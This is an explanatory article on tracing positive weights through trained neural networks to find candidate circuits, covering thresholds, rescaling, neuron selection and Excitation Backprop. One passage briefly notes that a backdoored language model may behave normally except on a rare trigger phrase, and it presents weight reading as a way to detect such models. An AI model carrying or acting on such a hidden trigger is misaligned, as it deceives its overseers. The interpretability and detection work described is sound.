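# Tracing positive weights downstream from chosen neurons to find circuits in a trained network

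## What a positive weight does to the next neuron

Tracing positive weights is a way to work out how a trained neural network produces some behaviour by reading its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. A researcher starts with a few neurons that seem related to the behaviour, finds the later neurons they connect to with the strongest positive weights, repeats the step from there, and treats the resulting pathway as a candidate mechanism. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It has no single founding paper. Much of it comes from Circuits, a research programme in which a group at OpenAI analysed an image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. Later researchers also read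 the weights of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### One layer

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer holds many neurons, and on a given input each neuron takes a value, its activation. The activations of one layer determine those of the next by the rule

h′ = f(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations in the earlier layer and h′ the list in the later one. W is a table of weights, one for each pair of an earlier and a later neuron. b is a list of biases, one constant for each later neuron, and f is a fixed function applied to each number separately. *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, uses ReLU ("rectified linear unit") as f, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

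For a single later neuron this is a weighted sum. Multiply each earlier neuron's activation by the weight on its connection, add up the products, add the bias, apply f. Suppose only two earlier neurons connect to the later one: A with a weight of +1.5 and B with a weight of −1. The later neuron's bias is −0.5. If A's activation is 2 and B's is 1, the later neuron's input is

(1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5

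and ReLU leaves it at 1.5. Other activations of A and B give other results:

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Input to the later neuron | Its activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Raising A by 1 raises the input by 1.5, and raising B by 1 lowers it by 1. This is why people call a positive weight excitatory and a negative one inhibitory. These terms are older than deep learning. *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* (McClelland, 1988) describes units that excite or inhibit one another according to the sign of the weight between them, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the Circuits programme, uses the words the same way.

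In a convolutional image classifier such as InceptionV1, the same neuron is repeated at every position in the image, so the "weight" between two neurons is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position. Calling a connection positive therefore summarises its grid. For example, Olah and colleagues show a 5 × 5 grid between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, with strong positive entries along the line of the curve and small negative or zero entries around them.

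### When "positive means excites" holds

When neuron A has a positive weight to a later neuron, a rise in A's activation always raises the later neuron's input. Anyone tracing a pathway wants to make a stronger claim, that the later neuron becomes more active when A is active. For a given input to the network, that claim requires two conditions to hold.

A positive weight affects the later neuron's output only when that neuron is near or above its threshold. In the fourth and fifth rows of the table, B keeps the input well below zero, so raising A from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change the output, even though the weight is still +1.5. The later neuron activates only once A passes 3. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains this with the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a small change in the input either passes through in full or has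 no effect. The bias sets the threshold. With a bias of −0.5, the contributions from A and B have to add up to more than 0.5 before the later neuron activates.

A's activation must also not be negative. ReLU guarantees this for any neuron inside the network, but many recent language models do not use ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes SwiGLU, which the Llama and OLMo models use. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two numbers from the same input, passes one through Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be negative because the second number can have either sign. If A's activation is −2, a weight of +1.5 contributes −3, and the "excitatory" connection pushes the later neuron down. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, handle this by counting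 each such neuron as two, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations, with output weights of opposite sign. A gated neuron therefore has two sets of excitatory connections, and the sign of its activation on a given input determines which set to trace.

(Swish and GELU, another smooth substitute for ReLU, also dip slightly below zero by themselves when the input is negative. Over part of that range they slope downwards, so that a rise in the input lowers the output a little. The effect is small.)

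All this concerns a single step. Over several steps, the sign of a weight can also mislead in other ways. For example, two negative weights in a row raise the neuron at the end.

### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A weight of +1.5 from A to a later neuron can't be interpreted until someone knows what the two neurons respond to. In his lecture slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore starts with understanding the neurons and then moves to the weights between them. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from the glossary in *Zoom In*.

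In that glossary, a feature is a scalar function of the input, meaning that it gives one number for each input. A single neuron is a feature in this sense, and so is a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in the same layer. A *meaningful* feature responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In practice, researchers use "feature" for both the property and whatever responds to it, and the term has since broadened. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes its use for neurons, circuit nodes, and the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns (a second network trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few directions). "Upstream" means in an earlier layer, and "downstream" means in a later one.

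The 2020 glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between nodes in adjacent layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reserves the word for subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions. Any pathway found by tracing weights meets the glossary's definition, whether or not it does anything in particular, but it meets the stricter one only if it carries out an identifiable computation. Following weights does not establish that, so a traced pathway is better thought of as a candidate circuit.

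Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic, and describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check that it was not detecting some feature cats and cars share, they generated images that excite it strongly, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight combines 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot inspect one by one. A positive weight out of the cat-and-car neuron may exist because the next neuron responds to cars, but cats will also raise that neuron's input.

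The suspected cause is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by their wheels and windows. The next layer has no equally pure car detector, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, since a later layer can still distinguish which of the two was present. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which leaves room for many more features than neurons. A strong positive weight from a car neuron to a dog neuron therefore need not mean that the network treats cars as evidence of dogs.

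It is less settled than it was a few years ago how much of an obstacle this is in current language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, with the features of transcoders, which are learned approximations of a layer that researchers adopted largely because neurons seemed too muddled to use. They tested how well the inputs that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. The neurons did about as well as the transcoder features when only the strongest activations counted, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. So a label based on a neuron's top examples may be accurate for strong activations and wrong for weak ones, even though the outgoing weight is the same for both.

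### Weight, activation, attribution, ablation effect

People often mistake a claim about one of these four quantities for a claim about another. The small sum is enough to tell them apart. In its first row, A is 2 and B is 1.

The weight from A to the later neuron is 1.5. Training set this weight, and it stays the same on every input, while A's activation is 2 on this input and changes with the input. In McClelland's account, patterns of activation represent what the network is currently processing, and the connections store what it knows.

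An attribution estimates how much one component contributed to another on a given input. The simplest attribution is the activation times the weight, which is 3 for A and −1 for B.

To measure A's ablation effect, we replace its activation with zero (an average or the value from another input would also do), run the sum again, and see what changes. The later neuron's input falls from 1.5 to −1.5, but its activation falls only from 1.5 to 0. The ablation effect is therefore a drop of 1.5, half the size of A's attribution. The other half of A's contribution raised the neuron's input from −1.5 to its threshold at 0, a range over which ReLU always outputs zero. Ablating B raises the activation from 1.5 to 2.5, a change of exactly 1, which matches the size of B's attribution. The two measures can thus agree for one connection and disagree for another, even on the same input and at the same neuron.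 In a full network the gap can be wider, since researchers usually measure the effect at the output, many layers later.

If A is inactive, its activation, attribution and zero-ablation effect are all 0, but the weight is still 1.5. A strong positive weight from A to this neuron therefore isn't enough to show that A drives it, which requires evidence about actual inputs.

### Why read weights at all

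The weight is the only one of the four that does not depend on an input, though it looks like the least informative. *Activation Atlas*, an article on visualising what image classifiers have learned, says the major weakness of looking at activations is that each picture shows the network's response to only one input. Using more inputs helps, but they are still only a sample. *Weight Oracles* (2026) applies this concern to safety, arguing that activation-based methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to try. A model with a backdoor, trained to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, may look ordinary on every sample that lacks the phrase, even though the weights responsible for the misbehaviour are always present.

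*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens working from weights alone to reading a program rather than watching it run. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had already compared weights to the compiled instructions of a program whose source code is missing. They also draw a comparison with neuroscience, where a map of which neurons connect to which would still lack the sign and strength of each connection. Researchers studying artificial networks can read both directly from the weights.

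Tracing weights has the real but limited advantage of not requiring a sample of inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from its weights and without any image dataset, and describes the resulting explanations as input-independent. It acknowledges in a footnote that a component's actual contribution also depends on how well the input matches the direction to which that component is sensitive. Weights determine what a neuron would do to the next one if it were active, but they do not show how often it is active, or whether it ever is. Researchers also commonly name neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them, and naming them this way still requires a sample of inputs.

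Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must be predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. A map of positive connections is much easier to make than an explanation that meets these standards. It applies to every input, but it leaves out inhibition, thresholds and the activations that occur in practice. How much can such a map tell us about what a group of neurons does?

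## Choosing candidate neurons and following their strongest positive weights

Tracing positive weights is common practice, and the closest thing to a full account of the procedure is *Visualizing Weights*. Voss and colleagues fix a neuron of interest, pick the connections with the largest weights, and generate images that strongly excite the neurons at both ends to find out what they respond to. They mostly work backwards, from a neuron to its inputs, and they leave open how to choose the neuron in the first place. Run forwards, with that gap filled, the procedure looks like this:

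1. Choose a few candidate neurons that some evidence links to the behaviour.
2. List each candidate's weights to the neurons in the next layer and discard the negative ones.
3. Put the remaining weights on a common scale.
4. Keep the k largest, or all those above a threshold.
5. Label each receiving neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it.
6. Treat the receiving neurons as new starting points and repeat from step 2.
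7. Stop at the output, or when the labels cease to make sense.

Following weights from layer to layer is a fairly old idea. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a method that Olden and colleagues published in 2004, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. The method ignores biases and activation functions but, unlike positive-only tracing, includes negative weights.

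Several recent methods keep the loop but use experiments instead of weights. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) also moves forwards from neuron to neuron, but it connects two neurons only if setting the earlier one to zero changes the later one's activation by more than a threshold. *NeurFlow* (2025) starts at an output and works back one layer at a time. An overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), defines circuit tracking as repeated interventions. Reading weights takes much less compute than any of these methods because it doesn't require running the network, but the result depends heavily on steps 1, 3 and 4.

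### Choosing by what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find candidate neurons is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a given neuron, and look at the top few. If they all show beds, the neuron is a candidate for circuits involving bedrooms. This also gives the neuron a label, but the label may fit only its strongest activations.

Selectivity turns the same idea into a number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the index

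selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues found little sign that highly selective neurons matter more to a network. They set neurons to zero one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons did almost nothing. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative correlation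 came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons, or the inputs that most excite a neuron, may therefore mislead. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect. They removed a bed-selective neuron from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Zhou and colleagues called selectivity a good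 predictor of a neuron's largest effect on any one class. But Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, described the correlation (about 0.22 in size) as significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, while many were unimportant.

Removing one neuron at a time can't show whether a network needs selective neurons, because other neurons may have the same function and compensate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one CIFAR-10 network, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network they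 tested.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity rises sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then falls in the early and middle layers. Preventing that rise made the finished network worse, but suppressing selectivity later did little harm. They conclude that the selective neurons left in these layers are largely remnants of early training. But throughout training, removing selective neurons from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones. Selectivity is therefore a better guide for choosing neurons in layers close to the output than in layers far from it.

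*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) agrees with the original finding in a different kind of model, one that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. Singh and Krishna found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise in these images, and reset them to the values they take on a clean image. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the reconstruction score lost to speckle. Resetting 64 first-layer neurons chosen by attribution (change in activation times the gradient of the reconstruction score) recovered 44.1%. The two sets differ in size and location, but attribution also did better in deeper layers with equal numbers of neurons, recovering 18.8% compared with −3.1% for the selective neurons. Choosing 64 first-layer neurons by how much speckle changed their activation was a reasonable compromise,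 recovering 29.1% compared with 44.7% for attribution.

At least one result points the other way. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), switching off 28 neurons of a language model, about 0.006% of the total, lowered performance by 17.8% when the neurons were those whose impact scores differed most between a target task and random inputs. Switching off the neurons with the highest average scores, or random neurons, made almost no difference. Choosing neurons by this difference may have worked because the scores measured impact rather than activation.

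Which neuron to start from depends on the question. A bed-selective neuron is a sensible choice for tracing where information about beds goes next, but a poor one for finding what makes the network answer "bedroom", unless there is separate evidence that the network uses that neuron.

### Probes and first screens

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. They then choose the neurons with large coefficients in the probe as candidates. This sometimes works well. In *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), removing the neurons that a probe ranked highest for one variable changed the network's final estimate much more than removing random or low-ranked ones.

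But a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily even though changing it hardly affects the output, and reports that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) favour such directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features both by a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answers far more often than removing the same number that ranked highly only on the probe's list.

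Probes that select only a few neurons may also keep either of two strongly correlated neurons, more or less arbitrarily, and a trace from the other could lead to entirely different neurons. As a quick check, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) suggests counting the selected neurons whose correlation with at least one neuron outside the selected set exceeds 0.7. If more than about 30% of the selected neurons meet this condition, the selection is suspect.

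The most direct evidence for choosing candidate neurons comes from an ablation screen, in which a researcher removes neurons one by one and keeps those that change the behaviour. Large models have too many neurons for this, so researchers often first estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the behaviour with respect to that activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) combined the two methods, taking the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, to avoid excluding neurons that are weak alone. Removing neurons one at a time can miss such neurons, since *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each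 separately.

If someone chooses candidate neurons because removing them changes the network's answer on certain inputs, removing them again on the same inputs doesn't confirm the traced pathway. Singh and Krishna avoided this problem by choosing their neurons on one set of scenes and testing them on new ones.

(Recurrence offers yet another clue. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that neurons which reappear across separately trained copies of a language model do more damage when removed than those which don't.)

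### Why raw weights are not comparable

In a ReLU network, the size of a weight is partly arbitrary, so ranking the candidate neurons' outgoing weights by size can be misleading.

Take one neuron, and call its input z. Its activation is ReLU(z), and it passes v × ReLU(z) to a later neuron, where v is the outgoing weight. Now multiply the neuron's incoming weights and its bias by some number s greater than 0. The input becomes sz. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change whether the input is above zero, so ReLU(sz) = s × ReLU(z), and the activation is s times what it was. If we also divide every outgoing weight by s, the later neuron receives

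(v / s) × s × ReLU(z) = v × ReLU(z)

which is what it received before. The network computes the same function on every input. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, list this among the changes that nobody could detect from a network's outputs, however many inputs they tried.

Neuron A from the earlier example had an activation of 2 and a weight of +1.5, and so contributed 3. With s = 10 it has an activation of 20 and a weight of 0.15. With s = 0.1 it has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 15. A threshold of 1 on the weights would drop A from one of these networks and keep it in the other, although the networks behave identically. The sign of the weight survives, because s is positive. (In the SwiGLU neurons of many language models, even the sign is a convention. Reversing the signs of the weights behind the ungated number, and of all the outgoing weights,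 changes nothing.)

The natural correction is to multiply each weight by the neuron's typical activation, which gives 3 in all three versions. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) draws a similar distinction between a "static" strength that adds up weights alone and one that includes activations sampled from real inputs. However, the correction makes the trace depend on a sample of inputs again, and it requires a definition of "typical". A neuron that fires rarely but strongly can have a negligible average activation over all inputs, so it may be better to average over the inputs where the behaviour occurs.

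An average can also overstate the importance of a neuron that is always on. If its activation is 5 on every input, it adds only a constant to the next neuron's input, which could be folded into that neuron's bias. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the variance of a neuron's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Asiaee rescaled a network's neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, without changing the network's function, and then selected the neurons to keep. Ranking by the combined score gave the same selection every time, while ranking by variance alone gave selections that overlapped about as much as random ones would.

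None of this helps much with the comparison in a forward trace, because step 2 has one sending neuron and many receivers. The sender's typical activation multiplies every weight on the list by the same number, so their order doesn't change. It matters only when comparing connections from different senders. The scale of the receivers, however, can distort the list. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) gives the general form of the rescaling, in which each neuron has its own factor and a weight is multiplied by the receiver's factor divided by the sender's. A receiver with large incoming weights and small outgoing ones will look like the main destination even if it passes very little on.

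One simple remedy is to also divide by the receiver's typical activation, which shows how much the connection contributes relative to the receiver's usual level. The other is to multiply the weight into the receiver by the weight out of it. The receiver's factor then cancels because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Computing this product along a path requires no data, but products over many layers have other problems.

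The rescaling argument shows that raw weight sizes can mislead, but in trained networks they still carry information. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a neuron's absolute weights predicted the damage from removing it, both overall and for the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues name the same sum as one of the best signals of importance in work on shrinking networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the distribution of a neuron's incoming weights indicates how much it matters. Sorting by raw weight is a reasonable first look, but a ranking that changes after correction for scale is weak evidence.

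### How many connections to keep

Even with a good scale, a trace grows quickly. Starting from five neurons and keeping ten connections each gives 50 paths after one layer, 500 after two and 5,000 after three, though many of them will run through the same neurons. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed each of 4,065 features in one layer of a model of gene activity and counted the features in three later layers that changed appreciably. Removing a feature changed 343 others on average and 2,138 at most, while eight features had no effect above the threshold. The study found these connections by ablation, not from weights, but anyone tracing weights has to deal with the same kind of spread. Tracing every feature also produced 27 times as many connections as an earlier study that started from 30 selected features.

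In practice, people look at only a small share of the weights. *Visualizing Weights* recommends focusing on the largest ones, and warns of a long tail of small ones that nobody has time to inspect. Voss and colleagues do not know how much the tail matters, but it could matter a lot. For example, if a neuron has ten incoming weights of 0.5 and a thousand of 0.02, and all the sending neurons have an activation of 1, the ten contribute 5 in total and the thousand contribute 20. The neurons with small weights may rarely be active together, or negative weights may cancel their contribution, but we can't tell whether either is true from a list of the ten largest weights.

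*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* gives a recent example of partial tracing. Researchers gave a language model the weights of small image classifiers and asked what the classifiers did. In one session the model reported tracing the evidence for each class through only 7 of 77 channels, and in another through 10 to 18 of 78 hidden neurons. Only some of the resulting claims held up.

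Keeping a neuron's top k connections always returns k of them, even if none are strong. A fixed threshold may return none, or hundreds. Either method can separate nearly equal weights. With weights of 0.9, 0.50 and 0.49, for example, a k of 2 drops the third receiver from the map, along with everything downstream of it. If the scores have a clear gap, the cutoff can go there. Otherwise, it helps to choose the cutoff by a rule and stick to it. Singh and Krishna tried sets of 8 to 256 neurons, took the smallest that achieved more than half the effect of restoring the whole layer, and fixed it before testing. Another option is to repeat the analysis at several cutoffs, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* does with thresholds of 30, 50 and 70% of the full group's effect. A pathway that appears at only one cutoff is probably a product of that cutoff.

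### Labelling the receivers and knowing when to stop

Labelling the receiving neurons can reveal features that few people would have thought to test for. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), researchers automatically labelled the neurons with the strongest weights to the output "carton" in an image classifier. One detected boxes, as expected. Another detected Chinese text, and on an example photograph it responded only to the watermark.

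Labels drawn from the weights alone are less reliable. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a language model feature whose strongest weights led back to the word pieces "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to its behavior. On a real prompt ending in "all", the word "all" contributed most. The weights were still partly right, because two of the feature's other strong connections also appeared on that prompt. It is safer to label a neuron by the inputs that activate it, as step 5 does, and use the weights only to decide where to look next.

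The trace has to end when neurons can no longer be clearly labeled, often well before the output. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons limited the original circuits work in later layers. Past that point, a researcher can still multiply weights but can no longer say what information the pathway carries.

### A small network

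A network with one input neuron, three neurons in the middle and one output is enough to show the method at work. The input neuron, a, is either 0 or 1. The others are

b = ReLU(0.5a)

c = ReLU(1 − 2a)

d = ReLU(3a − 5)

y = 0.4b − 2c + 2d

Take a as the candidate and ask how it affects y. Its outgoing weights are +0.5 to b, −2 to c and +3 to d. Positive-only tracing discards the connection to c and follows the other two to the output, where b has a weight of +0.4 and d has a weight of +2. Multiplying along each path gives the ranking:

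| Path | Weight from a | Weight to y | Product | Result of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d → y | +3 | +2 | 6 | ranked first |
| a → b → y | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.2 | ranked second |
| a → c → y | −2 | −2 | not computed | dropped at the first step |

The choices described above affect even this tiny map. A threshold of 1 on the first weight removes b and leaves only d. If we rescale b by a factor of 20, so that b = ReLU(10a) and its weight to y is 0.02, the network computes the same output, but b now has the largest weight from a. The product of b's two weights is still 0.2, so the ranking by product doesn't change.

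According to the trace, a raises y mainly through d, along a path thirty times as strong as the one through b. The trace leaves out the biases of c and d and does not involve running the network on either value of a.

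## Following positive weights through many layers

A path product, like the 6 and the 0.2 in the last table, is how much that path raises the last neuron's input when the first neuron's activation rises by 1, provided that every ReLU neuron in between is above its threshold. When several paths join the same two neurons, their products add up, so the two positive paths from a to y give a total of 6.2.

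### Adding up the paths

Nobody can list the paths in a large network, but matrix multiplication adds them up without a list. Take two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, each with a row for every later neuron and a column for every earlier one. The path from neuron k through neuron j to neuron i has the product W₂[i, j] × W₁[j, k]. The sum over every neuron j in the middle layer is

(W₂W₁)[i, k] = Σⱼ W₂[i, j] × W₁[j, k]

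which is the definition of a matrix product. With more layers, we multiply by more matrices. Olden and colleagues' method from 2004 is this calculation with the negative weights left in.

For positive-only tracing, replace every negative weight with zero and call the result W⁺. Any path with a negative step now has a product of 0, so W₂⁺W₁⁺ adds up only the paths whose weights are all positive. (It also loses paths with two negative weights, such as the one through c, whose product would be +4.)

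Going layer by layer takes far less computation than following each path separately. Suppose four layers of 100 neurons lie between a starting neuron and a final one. There are 100⁴, or 100 million, paths between the two, but going layer by layer takes about 30,000 multiplications. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, uses the same shortcut. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) write the gradient as a sum over all paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the neurons along it. They note that a single backward pass replaces a sum over a number of paths that may grow exponentially.

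In a ReLU network, each neuron's activation function has a slope of 0 or 1, which acts as a gate. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) therefore splits each path's contribution into a product of weights, which is the same for every input, and a product of gates, which depends on which neurons are active. Tracing only the weights is equivalent to setting every gate to 1.

### Excitation Backprop

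Excitation Backprop is the clearest published rule for following only positive weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it to find the part of a picture that a classifier associates with a given label (*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, 2016). It starts at an output such as "tabby cat" and works back towards the image, in the opposite direction from the traces described so far.

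Zhang and colleagues count weights of zero as excitatory, along with positive ones. They assume that activations are never negative, and that a neuron's activation rises with its confidence that it has detected its feature. They then describe a random walk. From neuron i, the walk steps back to neuron j in the layer before with probability

P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ

where aⱼ is the activation of j and wⱼᵢ is the weight from j to i. The sum covers only the neurons with excitatory connections to i, and the probability of stepping to any other neuron is 0.

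For example, suppose that three neurons connect to i:

| Earlier neuron | Activation | Weight to i | Contribution | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | +1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| second | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| third | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The third neuron cancels most of what the other two contribute, but the rule leaves it out, so the walk would have the same probabilities if that neuron's weight were −0.1.

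A neuron's "winning probability" is the chance that the walk passes through it. The probability of one path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a neuron's winning probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from the output to it. Zhang and colleagues compute it layer by layer, multiplying the starting distribution by each matrix of probabilities in turn. The name comes from an older model of visual attention in which the most relevant neurons at each layer win and the rest drop out, so that model can only mark a neuron as relevant or not.

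The rule includes activations, so its result depends on the image. But it avoids the problem of scale, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change its contributions.

Other researchers call the same rule z⁺. It is one setting of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide an output's score among the inputs that produced it. Another setting, LRP-γ, keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that LRP-γ approaches the z⁺ rule as the extra weight grows.

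Excitation Backprop distinguished poorly between classes. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added a "non-elephant" output, which has the elephant output's weights with the signs reversed. They subtracted its map from the elephant map, which canceled whatever the two had in common, and kept only the positive remainder. Because the maps depend linearly on the starting distribution, the researchers could subtract just below the output and send the difference down in one pass.

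They tested the maps by checking whether the brightest point fell on the named object. On difficult photographs, where the object is small and something else is also present, the plain maps from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) were right 60.4% of the time and the contrastive maps 72.3%. A map based on the ordinary gradient scored 61.4%, so the positive-only rule beat the gradient only with the subtraction. But the subtraction also raised the error in drawing a box around a picture's main object from 38.7% to 57.0%, because contrastive maps usually highlight only an object's most distinctive part.

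### Why different starting points lead to the same place

The similarity between classes is a consequence of multiplying matrices that have no negative entries. To see this in the smallest possible case, take layers of two neurons, with every layer connected to the next by

M = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

Each neuron passes 0.6 of its signal to its counterpart in the next layer and 0.4 to the other neuron there. One trace starts at the first neuron, (1, 0), and another at the second, (0, 1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

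| Layers passed | Trace from (1, 0) | Trace from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

The difference between the two traces shrinks by a factor of five at every layer. After three layers, it is hard to tell from the result alone which neuron the trace started from, even though each neuron's strongest connection always leads to its own counterpart.

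Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns, the product of the sequence approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c times a single number, γᵀv. The starting vector affects the size of the result but not its direction, so it can't affect which neurons rank as more important.

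One exclusion covers a column of zeros, which belongs to a neuron that passes nothing on. The other covers perpendicular columns. Two columns without negative entries are perpendicular only if no row is non-zero in both, so the two neurons connect to entirely different neurons in the next layer and their signals can't mix there.

Sixt and colleagues illustrate the proof with a cone. The columns of the first matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Each column of the product with the second matrix is a sum of those vectors with non-negative multipliers, so it lies inside the cone. The new columns span a narrower cone, the next matrix narrows it again, and eventually only one direction is left. The argument needs non-negative matrices because a negative multiplier could produce a vector outside the cone.

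Real networks have a finite number of layers, so how quickly the cone narrows matters more than where it ends. In a simulation with layer sizes modelled on VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices in which half the entries were zero. After seven matrices, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the rounding error of the computer. (Clipping weights that are as often negative as positive would also leave about half zeros.)

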